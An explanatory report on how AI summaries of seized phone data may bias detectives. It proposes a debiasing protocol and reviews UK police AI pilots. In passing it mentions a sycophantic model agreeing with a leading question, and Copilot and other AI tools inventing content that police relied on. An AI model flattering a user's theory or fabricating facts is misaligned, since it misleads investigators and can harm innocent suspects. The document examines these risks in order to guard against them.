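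The review of the Mayfield case found that excessive faith in the search software, a form of automation bias, had not contributed to the examiners' error. The software had preselected a fingerprint that was a very close lookalike, and the examiners then persuaded themselves that it matched. A detective could likewise be sceptical of a machine summary and still misread the messages it had picked out.

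A defence expert also verified the mistaken identification of Mayfield, according to slides from NIST, the US standards institute. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a crime scene print before comparing it with anything, and that the FBI adopt procedures for blind verification.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that the FBI had made the first of these changes. Examiners must now complete and document their analysis before they view any known print. They trace the smudged print ridge by ridge, and during comparison, they generally look at the poor print before the good one. The review calls this linear approach "at least in part a response" to its findings on circular reasoning.

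The procedure addresses only one of the six causes. A careful examiner could follow every step and still wrongly match Mayfield's print, because the prints were alike. Similarly, a detective who reads the messages before the summary could still misread a message about a pram as one about a parcel of drugs.

### Detectives and prosecutors

Dror applies the same principles to the rest of the justice system. A detective or prosecutor evaluating a case should look at the more objective evidence first, such as camera footage before eyewitness statements. People should also form their own hypothesis before they hear anyone else's. Police often brief a crime scene investigator on what happened at a scene before she sees it. Dror would have her look first, work out what she thinks happened, and then compare that with the police theory.

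For people who do not need to combine evidence, he goes further and recommends compartmentalization, giving each person only the information her task requires. Someone who collected fingerprints at a scene, for example, should not also compare them in the laboratory, because she already knows too much about the case. He also wants police, laboratories and prosecutors to document every communication between them. The documentation might by itself make them more reluctant to pass on irrelevant details.

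A detective has to combine evidence, so she can't avoid knowing about the rest of the case for long, but a colleague can read one set of messages for her without seeing the other evidence.

### A protocol for one phone

The following protocol is an illustration that no police force has tested. Suppose the phone with 200,000 messages belongs to Adam, whose "package" was his sister's pram, and the messages cover four years.

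Before anyone runs a search, the detective writes down a neutral question. "What did Adam arrange to collect or deliver that week, and for whom?" is better than "When did Adam collect the drugs?", because the second question assumes that he collected drugs and gives a sycophantic model more to agree with.

She then reads some of the raw material without opening the summary. She needs a fixed rule for choosing what to read, or her theory will bias the selection. One simple rule is to read every message from the week in question, across all apps and senders. An average week on this phone holds about 960 messages, which take 80 minutes to read at five seconds each. If Adam's sister explained the pram that week, the detective will find the explanation, even though the model never connected the two threads. She records what she thinks the messages show, at least one other explanation, and how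 sure she is. She keeps this note out of the software because the doctors' first answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

Now she opens the summary and checks its 57 citations. Whenever she changes her mind, she writes down which message changed it. LSU's limits on revision would make little sense here, because she has read less than half a percent of the phone and ought to change her mind if she learns something new. But if she can cite only the summary, she has adopted the model's interpretation without evidence.

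The next step is a contrary query, a second search for evidence that would clear the suspect. She might ask for messages suggesting that Adam collected something innocent on Thursday or was somewhere else. In the earlier example, a second search raised the number of exonerating messages found from 9 to about 26. It adds only about 20 new messages for her to read, so it takes little extra work. A colleague could write the query if she can't think of an innocent explanation herself.

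Finally, a second reviewer reads the messages the case depends on. He does not know what Adam is suspected of, what the summary claims or what the detective concluded. He receives the important threads with several days of conversation before and after the messages, mixed with ordinary threads from the same phone, and answers the neutral question. If he thinks the package is just shopping, the detective's reading probably comes more from her theory than from the words.

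| Step | Main bias it targets | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Confirmation bias in the search | A few minutes |
| Reading and recording a view before the summary | Anchoring | 80 minutes |
| Checking citations and logging changes | Automation bias, especially commission errors | 114 minutes |
| Contrary query | Omission errors and confirmation bias | 41 minutes |
| Blind second reviewer | Contextual bias | Up to 80 minutes of a colleague's time |

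The detective would need about four hours, half of the working day she had for this phone. She could use the rest to read about 2,900 more messages.

The protocol can't make the detective neutral. She suspected Adam before she examined the phone, and reading the messages before the summary keeps the summary from influencing her but doesn't remove that suspicion. Only the blind reviewer starts without her theory. The rule about reading one week of messages also depends on knowing when the crime happened, so it would not work for a year-long conspiracy.

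### Why random sampling can't replace the contrary query

A force might prefer a check that doesn't require anyone to imagine how the suspect could be innocent, such as having a detective read 1,000 messages picked at random from the 199,943 that the first search left out. This would take about 83 minutes. Finding nothing relevant would be reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because the unread messages could still include relevant ones.

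If a share p of the unselected messages is relevant, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains no relevant ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. So if the detective finds no relevant messages in the sample, he or she can say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 0.3 percent of the unselected messages are relevant. On this phone, up to about 600 unselected messages could still be relevant.

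In the example, the first search missed 21 exonerating messages. The table shows the chance that a sample includes at least one relevant message, and how much a reviewer would have to read to raise that chance to 95 percent.

| Relevant messages left out | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains one | Messages to read for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 190,000 | 264 hours |
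| 21 | 10% | 26,600 | 37 hours |
| 100 | 39% | 5,900 | 8 hours |
| 600 | 95% | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |

The contrary query finds about 17 of the 21 missed messages in half the time that a sample of 1,000 takes.

However, the figure of 17 depends on an invented rate and on searching for the right innocent explanation. A search for deliveries to his sister will not find a message about a broken-down bus. A random sample does not require guessing the explanation, and it is good at revealing large failures. If the tool could not read one of the languages on the phone and so missed 4,000 relevant messages, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include several of them. Sampling is therefore useful for testing the software, though it is a poor way to look for an alibi.

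Even if a sample happens to include a message that clears the suspect, it helps only if the reader recognises that message. "Bus is dead, eat without me" clears a man only if she knows where he was supposed to be at that moment. Reading random hours of conversation instead of single messages would give her more context but weaken the statistics, because neighbouring messages tend to be about the same thing.

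### Tests of blinding and order

The evidence for withholding information is stronger than the evidence for delaying it. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested both with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing offenders. Participants read about a man serving four years for raping a colleague and scored him on a standard risk scale, which uses an offender's age and criminal history. The researchers told everyone that the correct score meant a below-average risk of reoffending. Participants then said whether their own assessment would match the score or be higher or lower.

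Some participants saw only the facts the scale requires. Others also read irrelevant details that made the man they were scoring seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim, either at the start or after they had scored him.

| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Departed from the score | Departed, among those who scored him correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48% | 41% |
| At the start | 76% | 82% |
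| After scoring | 72% | 76% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the score went higher. The irrelevant details clearly biased people, and holding those details back until after the scoring hardly helped. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if sequencing had no effect than if it reduced bias. But this ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who used the scale incorrectly, so the evidence against sequencing is not very strong.

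Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop the LSU-E worksheet, published a critique that Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarize and answer in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. The critics' main objection was that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information rather than show it later. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that excluding it is often impossible in psychological assessment, where no one has defined which information is relevant. They accept that they tested only one element of LSU-E and that their participants were laypeople.

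The experiment also left out the step that matters most when reviewing a phone, which is recording one's own judgment before seeing irrelevant details. Participants filled in the scale before they saw those details but recorded their own view of the man's risk only afterwards, so they had no earlier judgment to defend or to explain changing. The experiments in which doctors diagnosed before seeing a machine's advice are closer to the protocol, and their results were mixed.

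Recording an early view can bias how a reviewer reads later evidence. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one, and the two tended to match. Some of this is unsurprising, since people who find the evidence convincing at first will often still find it convincing later. But *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes two experiments by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors came to favour one verdict partway through a trial and then interpreted new evidence as supporting it. A detective who writes "Adam is a courier" on the first morning might likewise read the summary as supporting that view. The protocol therefore has her record what the messages show, with another possible explanation, and leave the question of guilt for later.

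Telling people to ignore biasing information they have already seen doesn't work well. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis, with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to disregard it. They also cite an experiment in which police officers rated a statement's quality higher when irrelevant background information supported the speaker's credibility. Dror reports that a suspect's race can bias prosecutors' charging decisions, and that this bias is smaller when prosecutors don't know the suspect's race. These findings support using a blind second reviewer more than they support changing the order in which the detective reviews the material.

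Experts also disagree about the right order for reviewing evidence. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists, with a median of 14 years' experience as expert witnesses, how they would judge whether a child's account of sexual abuse was valid. The file contained a video of the police interview, a verbatim transcript of it, and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the video, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would start with the video and then read the transcript and the statement. The others chose different orders or none. The survey covered only preferences, so it can't show which order leads to better judgments.

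The split shows that LSU-E's three criteria can conflict. Psychologists who preferred the video called it the original and most accurate evidence, but some of the others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The video is therefore the more objective item and possibly also the more biasing one. Dror's own advice varies with the case. He wants jurors to hear a recording before they see its transcript, but suggests judging a witness's credibility from a transcript so that the reader doesn't see the witness's race. A voice message on a phone raises the same problem, because an angry tone is part of the evidence but can also prejudice the listener. A force would have to pick an order and apply it in every case, so that detectives don't choose whichever suits their theory.

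### Objections from practice

Detectives need context to understand messages, and a procedure that withholds the wrong context can do harm. *Letter to the Editor re* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021), an otherwise favourable response to LSU-E, discusses the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the widely circulated video beforehand to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for an autopsy and that nobody should hide them at any stage.

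A blind reviewer of Adam's messages could make a similar mistake if he didn't know that "Mum's" was the name of a pub. He therefore needs a sheet of neutral facts, such as names, relationships, nicknames and places. Somebody who knows the case has to write it, and could reveal the detectives' theory by explaining only the suspicious words. The force should keep the sheet with the file so that the defence can see what the reviewer knew.

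Freeman and Strömmer suggest adding a counterfactual check, in which the investigator keeps the facts the same but imagines different people. They ask whether anyone would doubt that the death was a homicide if a large Black man had knelt on the neck of a slight white woman. A detective reading a seized message could imagine finding it on the phone of somebody she doesn't suspect. "I'll get the package Thursday" would look like an errand if Adam's sister had sent it. The check takes a minute and requires no second reviewer, but it relies on the detective's imagination, and thinking about alternatives has had weak effects in other experiments.

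In a small force, everyone may already have heard about the case. Two neighbouring forces could exchange reviewers, since a blind review takes little more than an hour. A supervisor who already knows the theory is a poor substitute, even if she is experienced. Police could also reserve blind review for cases that depend mainly on how somebody reads a few messages. According to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI’s Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, even the FBI uses blind verification only in certain cases, including those that involve a single identification, as Mayfield's did.

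A harder objection is that Dror and his colleagues built the method for comparing traces. A fingerprint examiner can analyse the whole crime scene print before she sees the suspect's, but the detective reads only one week of messages out of four years. Whoever set that rule has decided what the detective's first impression will be based on. She also can't examine the evidence before knowing who the suspect is, because she knows whose phone it is. The messages may prejudice her too. In reading Adam's week, she will see an ugly joke about violence that may have nothing to do with the offence.

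Assessing an offender's risk is more like detective work than comparing fingerprints is, because the assessor has to decide which facts matter. In the one experiment described above, sequencing had little effect on risk assessments, so a procedure that suits fingerprints may not work as well on conversations.

Evidence from real cases is also thin. In its 2011 follow-up, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General assessed whether the FBI had carried out its recommendations, not whether examiners now make fewer mistakes. It noted that several of the most significant recommendations still depended on unfinished research. The FBI's laboratory chiefs said that tracing ridges in sequence produces more reliable conclusions, but two critics of fingerprint methods quoted in the review found no research showing that examiners could do this reliably.

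Police forces could collect better evidence of how summaries affect detectives without waiting for an experiment, because the protocol already produces it. Each file would contain the detective's view before and after she read the summary, and the message behind every change. Researchers could count how often the summary changed a detective's mind, in which direction, and how often a blind reviewer then disagreed with her. They could not tell from the files alone who was right. But if summaries nearly always made detectives more certain of guilt, including in cases that prosecutors later dropped, the force would have good reason to examine how its software selects messages.

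## The plan for machine summaries in all police forces of England and Wales

A national programme just starting in England and Wales is probably the best opportunity to collect such evidence. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for artificial intelligence in policing, with £75 million over three years. According to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the centre will run pilots in up to ten forces over 2026–27 to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence". The government plans to extend the tools to all forces in 2027.

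Triage here is a form of preselection because it determines what an officer looks at first. Disclosure means giving the defence any material that could weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence's case.

### Hours saved and rules changed

Most of the published figures are about time. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* estimates that PoliceAI will free six million hours of police time a year by 2028, equivalent to 3,000 officers. At PoliceAI's launch, the policing minister Sarah Jones described a kidnapping case in which software got through 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early (Jones, in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*). A person watching at normal speed for three hours would have seen less than half a percent of that footage. The plea suggests the software found something important, but it can't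 show whether the rest of the footage contained anything in the suspect's favour.

In July the government also agreed to change the rules on reading evidence. The barrister Jonathan Fisher had reviewed disclosure and published 45 recommendations in March 2025. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) accepts his proposal to clarify in the official code of practice that police and prosecutors may use technology to find relevant material and have no duty to review every item by hand.

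The government was more cautious about schedules, the lists of relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use as evidence. Fisher wanted the code to allow technology to help create schedules. Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts, wanted AI to summarize the listed items once pilots had succeeded. The Home Office accepted both ideas with modifications. It promised to phase in the tools under human oversight and, before wider adoption, to check that their output is accurate and consistent in real working conditions.

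### The duty to look in both directions

Investigators in England and Wales must pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, whether these point towards or away from a suspect, and keep a record of relevant material. A disclosure officer then examines the material, lists the unused items on the schedules and alerts the prosecutor to anything that might help the defence.

Writing those descriptions is slow, but it gives somebody a reason to open a file unrelated to the detective's theory. An officer who had to describe every conversation on Adam's phone would have opened his sister's messages and might have noticed the pram. If software ranks that conversation as irrelevant and nobody opens it, the detective may wrongly believe she has pursued every reasonable line of enquiry.

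Officers probably do not read everything now. The Home Office claims that they manually process and summarise every potentially relevant file, but it also says the average fraud case has more than four million documents. At one minute per document, that would take about 67,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 30 officers. Existing guidance also encourages block listing, in which officers describe many files together. The reform may therefore change little in the largest cases. The risk is greater in medium-sized cases, where an officer might otherwise have opened each file.

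Machine-written schedules could help suspects. A tool that describes every item has to cover the sister's conversation, which a search based on the detective's question could miss. "Adam agrees to collect a pram on Thursday" would stand out to anyone who had read about the package. But if the software treats four years of messages as one item, it may well describe them as "family conversation" and leave out the pram again. The pilots should test triage and item-by-item description separately, because a tool could do one well and the other badly.

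Under Fisher's proposal, the defence can still object to how the prosecution identified or reviewed material, but it should object early and link the objection to its defence statement, which sets out the issues it disputes. Being able to object would not help Adam much if he had forgotten about the pram. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, fears a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed output as neutral and beyond challenge.

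### What Nectar found on the Bedfordshire phones

Police in Bedfordshire have already used software to process large amounts of phone evidence. The Guardian reported a case in which Nectar, a system from the American data company Palantir, processed 1.4 terabytes of data from seized phones, translated more than 100,000 messages and flagged about 120 possible offences.

Jones may have meant the same case when she described half a million e-books' worth of Romanian data that led police to a gang of thieves. The amounts would match if an average e-book is about three megabytes, but she did not name the force.

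A human translator who spent 30 seconds on each message would need more than 800 hours, so without the software the detectives would probably have read only a small part of the material. A rough translation of everything could reveal evidence for or against a suspect.

The 120 flags are harder to judge because they count the software's suggestions. A detective would need to check each one against the messages. If she doesn't read the language, a link to the source is less useful than usual, because she can compare the flag only with the machine's translation. Suppose the software translates a slang word for a car as "weapon" and then flags a weapons offence. She can't see the mistake because the flag and the translation agree. Somebody who knows the language has to read the original, ideally without knowing what the software flagged.

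Even if all 120 suggestions proved correct, detectives could still have missed exonerating evidence. If each suggestion rested on ten messages, together they would cover 1,200 messages, or about 1 percent of those translated. A list of possible offences also would not normally include a message that clears someone. A fuller account of the case would include how many suggestions proved correct when checked against the original messages, how many of the other messages anyone read, and whether anyone searched them for innocent explanations.

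Other forces may soon work in the same way. Computer Weekly has seen specifications that put local police intelligence and digital forensics, including mobile phone data, at the centre of wider police plans, with Nectar as one of two key tools. A spokesperson for the campaign group Privacy International told Computer Weekly that police "no longer" have to dedicate people to this kind of investigative work. The group is concerned about surveillance, but replacing people with software is also a risk for suspects, because a person might notice something the software doesn't flag.

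### Who told forces to pause, and what the pause covers

According to reports from June 2026, Alex Murray, the interim director of PoliceAI, has himself stopped some police forces from using generative AI to turn records of interviews into statements for court, because he doubted that it was accurate enough. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, citing the Financial Times, describes an order to forces across England and Wales, but also reports that Murray intervened only "in some cases". *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, draws on the same Financial Times interview and also mentions only some forces.

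According to Rzeczpospolita, he suggested that similar doubts apply to AI-made lists of material for disclosure, which are close to what his own centre is about to pilot. He still supports using AI to process large volumes of digital evidence, so the pause does not seem to cover the summaries that detectives read for themselves.

This division makes sense if the main danger is a false sentence in court, but less so if the danger is a false sentence directing the investigation. A witness can refuse to sign an inaccurate statement, and the defence can question her about it. But a summary that a detective reads on the first day may determine whom she interviews and which threads she opens, and the defence may never see it.

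Murray told the Financial Times that every force will have a policy to "check everything that it produces". Skitka's results suggest that such an instruction does little to help people catch false output, and even less to help them catch omissions. In the West Midlands, Microsoft's Copilot invented a football match. Anyone could have looked it up, but the force still used the false information in its decision-making about a proposed ban on visiting supporters.

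Nobody seems to have announced an end to the pause. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) treated it as current, and a Welsh news site republished the article in late October. That month the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), urged chief officers to review their AI policies, warning that staff could commit misconduct without realising it. The IOPC was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI.

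A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports an allegation that the detective told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, and the detective has not been charged. If the allegation is true, the misuse was deliberate and not a case of automation bias, but the paperwork could still have misled prosecutors who relied on it.

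### What the pilots would have to measure

Before the launch, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council joined PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, in organising a workshop on how to evaluate language models in policing. Participants spent a day and a half discussing and trying out systems for four tasks, including translating a recording from a suspect's phone and summarising a case for an officer taking it over. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues turned the discussion into 20 recommendations in a May 2026 policy brief, *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*.

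The brief says evaluators should define success before forces start using a system, compare it with human performance, and give more weight to errors that could do serious harm. One participant explained that a plain accuracy score misleads because the missing 5 percent of a transcript could contain a confession, while a transcript that is only 80 percent accurate may just lack "ums and ahs". Evaluators should also study how officers interpret and act on the output, and whether officers make the final decision themselves or defer to the output.

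Ogbonna and colleagues warn against treating saved time as proof of success, because officers may be faster when they accept output uncritically. If a tool saves no time, officers may be thinking carefully about its output. The government's headline figures rest on the opposite assumption. The Home Office notes, for example, that in 2022/23 officers spent about 532,000 hours on disclosure work and case files in cases where prosecutors later decided on no further action. Much of that work may have been wasted, but in some cases reading the evidence may have shown that the suspect should not face trial.

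The government plans to measure more than time. Jones promised "high-quality technical assessments of how well the AI performs", and the Home Office promised independent tests of the models for accuracy and bias. A new forum will agree on measures of accuracy, security and value for money. PoliceAI does not seem to have published an evaluation protocol or named the pilot forces, so the comparison below covers only the announced plans.

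| Possible measure | Government plans | PROBabLE Futures brief |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Yes, with targets | Not as proof of success |
| Accuracy of the output | Yes | Yes, with harmful errors weighted more heavily |
| How officers interpret and act on the output | Not specified | Yes |
| Relevant items the tool missed | Not specified | Partly, through error weighting |
| Incriminating and exonerating items counted separately | Not specified | Not specified |
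| How much raw material officers read | Not specified | Not specified |

As planned, the pilots would probably not detect tunnel vision. They could show that a tool writes accurate sentences and saves thousands of hours even if detectives using it read less and became more certain of the wrong suspect.

Jones wants PoliceAI to check the underlying models once on behalf of every force, which would avoid a lot of duplicated work. The Home Office prefers organisation-level assurance of technology to certification by individual officers. But the messages a tool selects also depend on the detective's question, and neither approach would reveal a one-sided question in a particular case.

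Jones takes facial recognition as the model for testing, because evaluators there know whose faces are in the crowd and can count the errors. A seized phone comes with no list of correct answers, and even a test that has one can mislead if it reports only a single score. Suppose evaluators plant 80 incriminating and 20 exonerating messages on a phone. One tool finds 64 of the incriminating messages and 6 of the exonerating ones, while another finds 56 and 14. Both tools score 70 out of 100, but the second finds more than twice as many exonerating messages.

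Weighting errors by harm, as the brief recommends, would distinguish the two tools. If missing an exonerating message counts five times as much as missing an incriminating one, the first tool has a penalty of 86 and the second has a penalty of 54. But police officers and defence lawyers would probably choose different weights. Reporting the miss rates for exonerating and incriminating messages separately avoids the need to agree on one.

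The brief also recommends time-stamped bullet points instead of narrative summaries, because participants thought that readers infer too much from a story. This is plausible, but it rests on their impressions rather than a comparison of the two formats. Bullet points can leave out the message about the bus too. The pilots could compare the formats and test whether detectives do better if they read part of the phone's contents before the summary.

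Other recommendations would make measurement easier. Ogbonna and colleagues want officers to do some tasks occasionally without a language model to keep their skills. In November, a report by the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad argued that newer officers should still sift some evidence by hand, because they may not otherwise learn to recognise a tool's mistakes (LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*). If one officer reviewed a phone by hand and another reviewed it with the tool, each exercise would also show what each method missed. Software could record how long each officer spent on the original messages, and both officers could write down how likely they thought it was that the suspect was guilty.

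The pilots are too short for evaluators to rely on real cases to reveal wrongful convictions. They run for one financial year, and the government already plans to expand the tools in 2027, whereas it took more than four years to clear Kees B. and about ten to clear Guy Paul Morin. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes an earlier police pilot of AI-written witness statements, which measured readability and found some invented content. Evaluators can check for both by examining the text. To measure how a summary affects a detective's judgment, they would have to give detectives test phones with planted messages before the tools reach every force.
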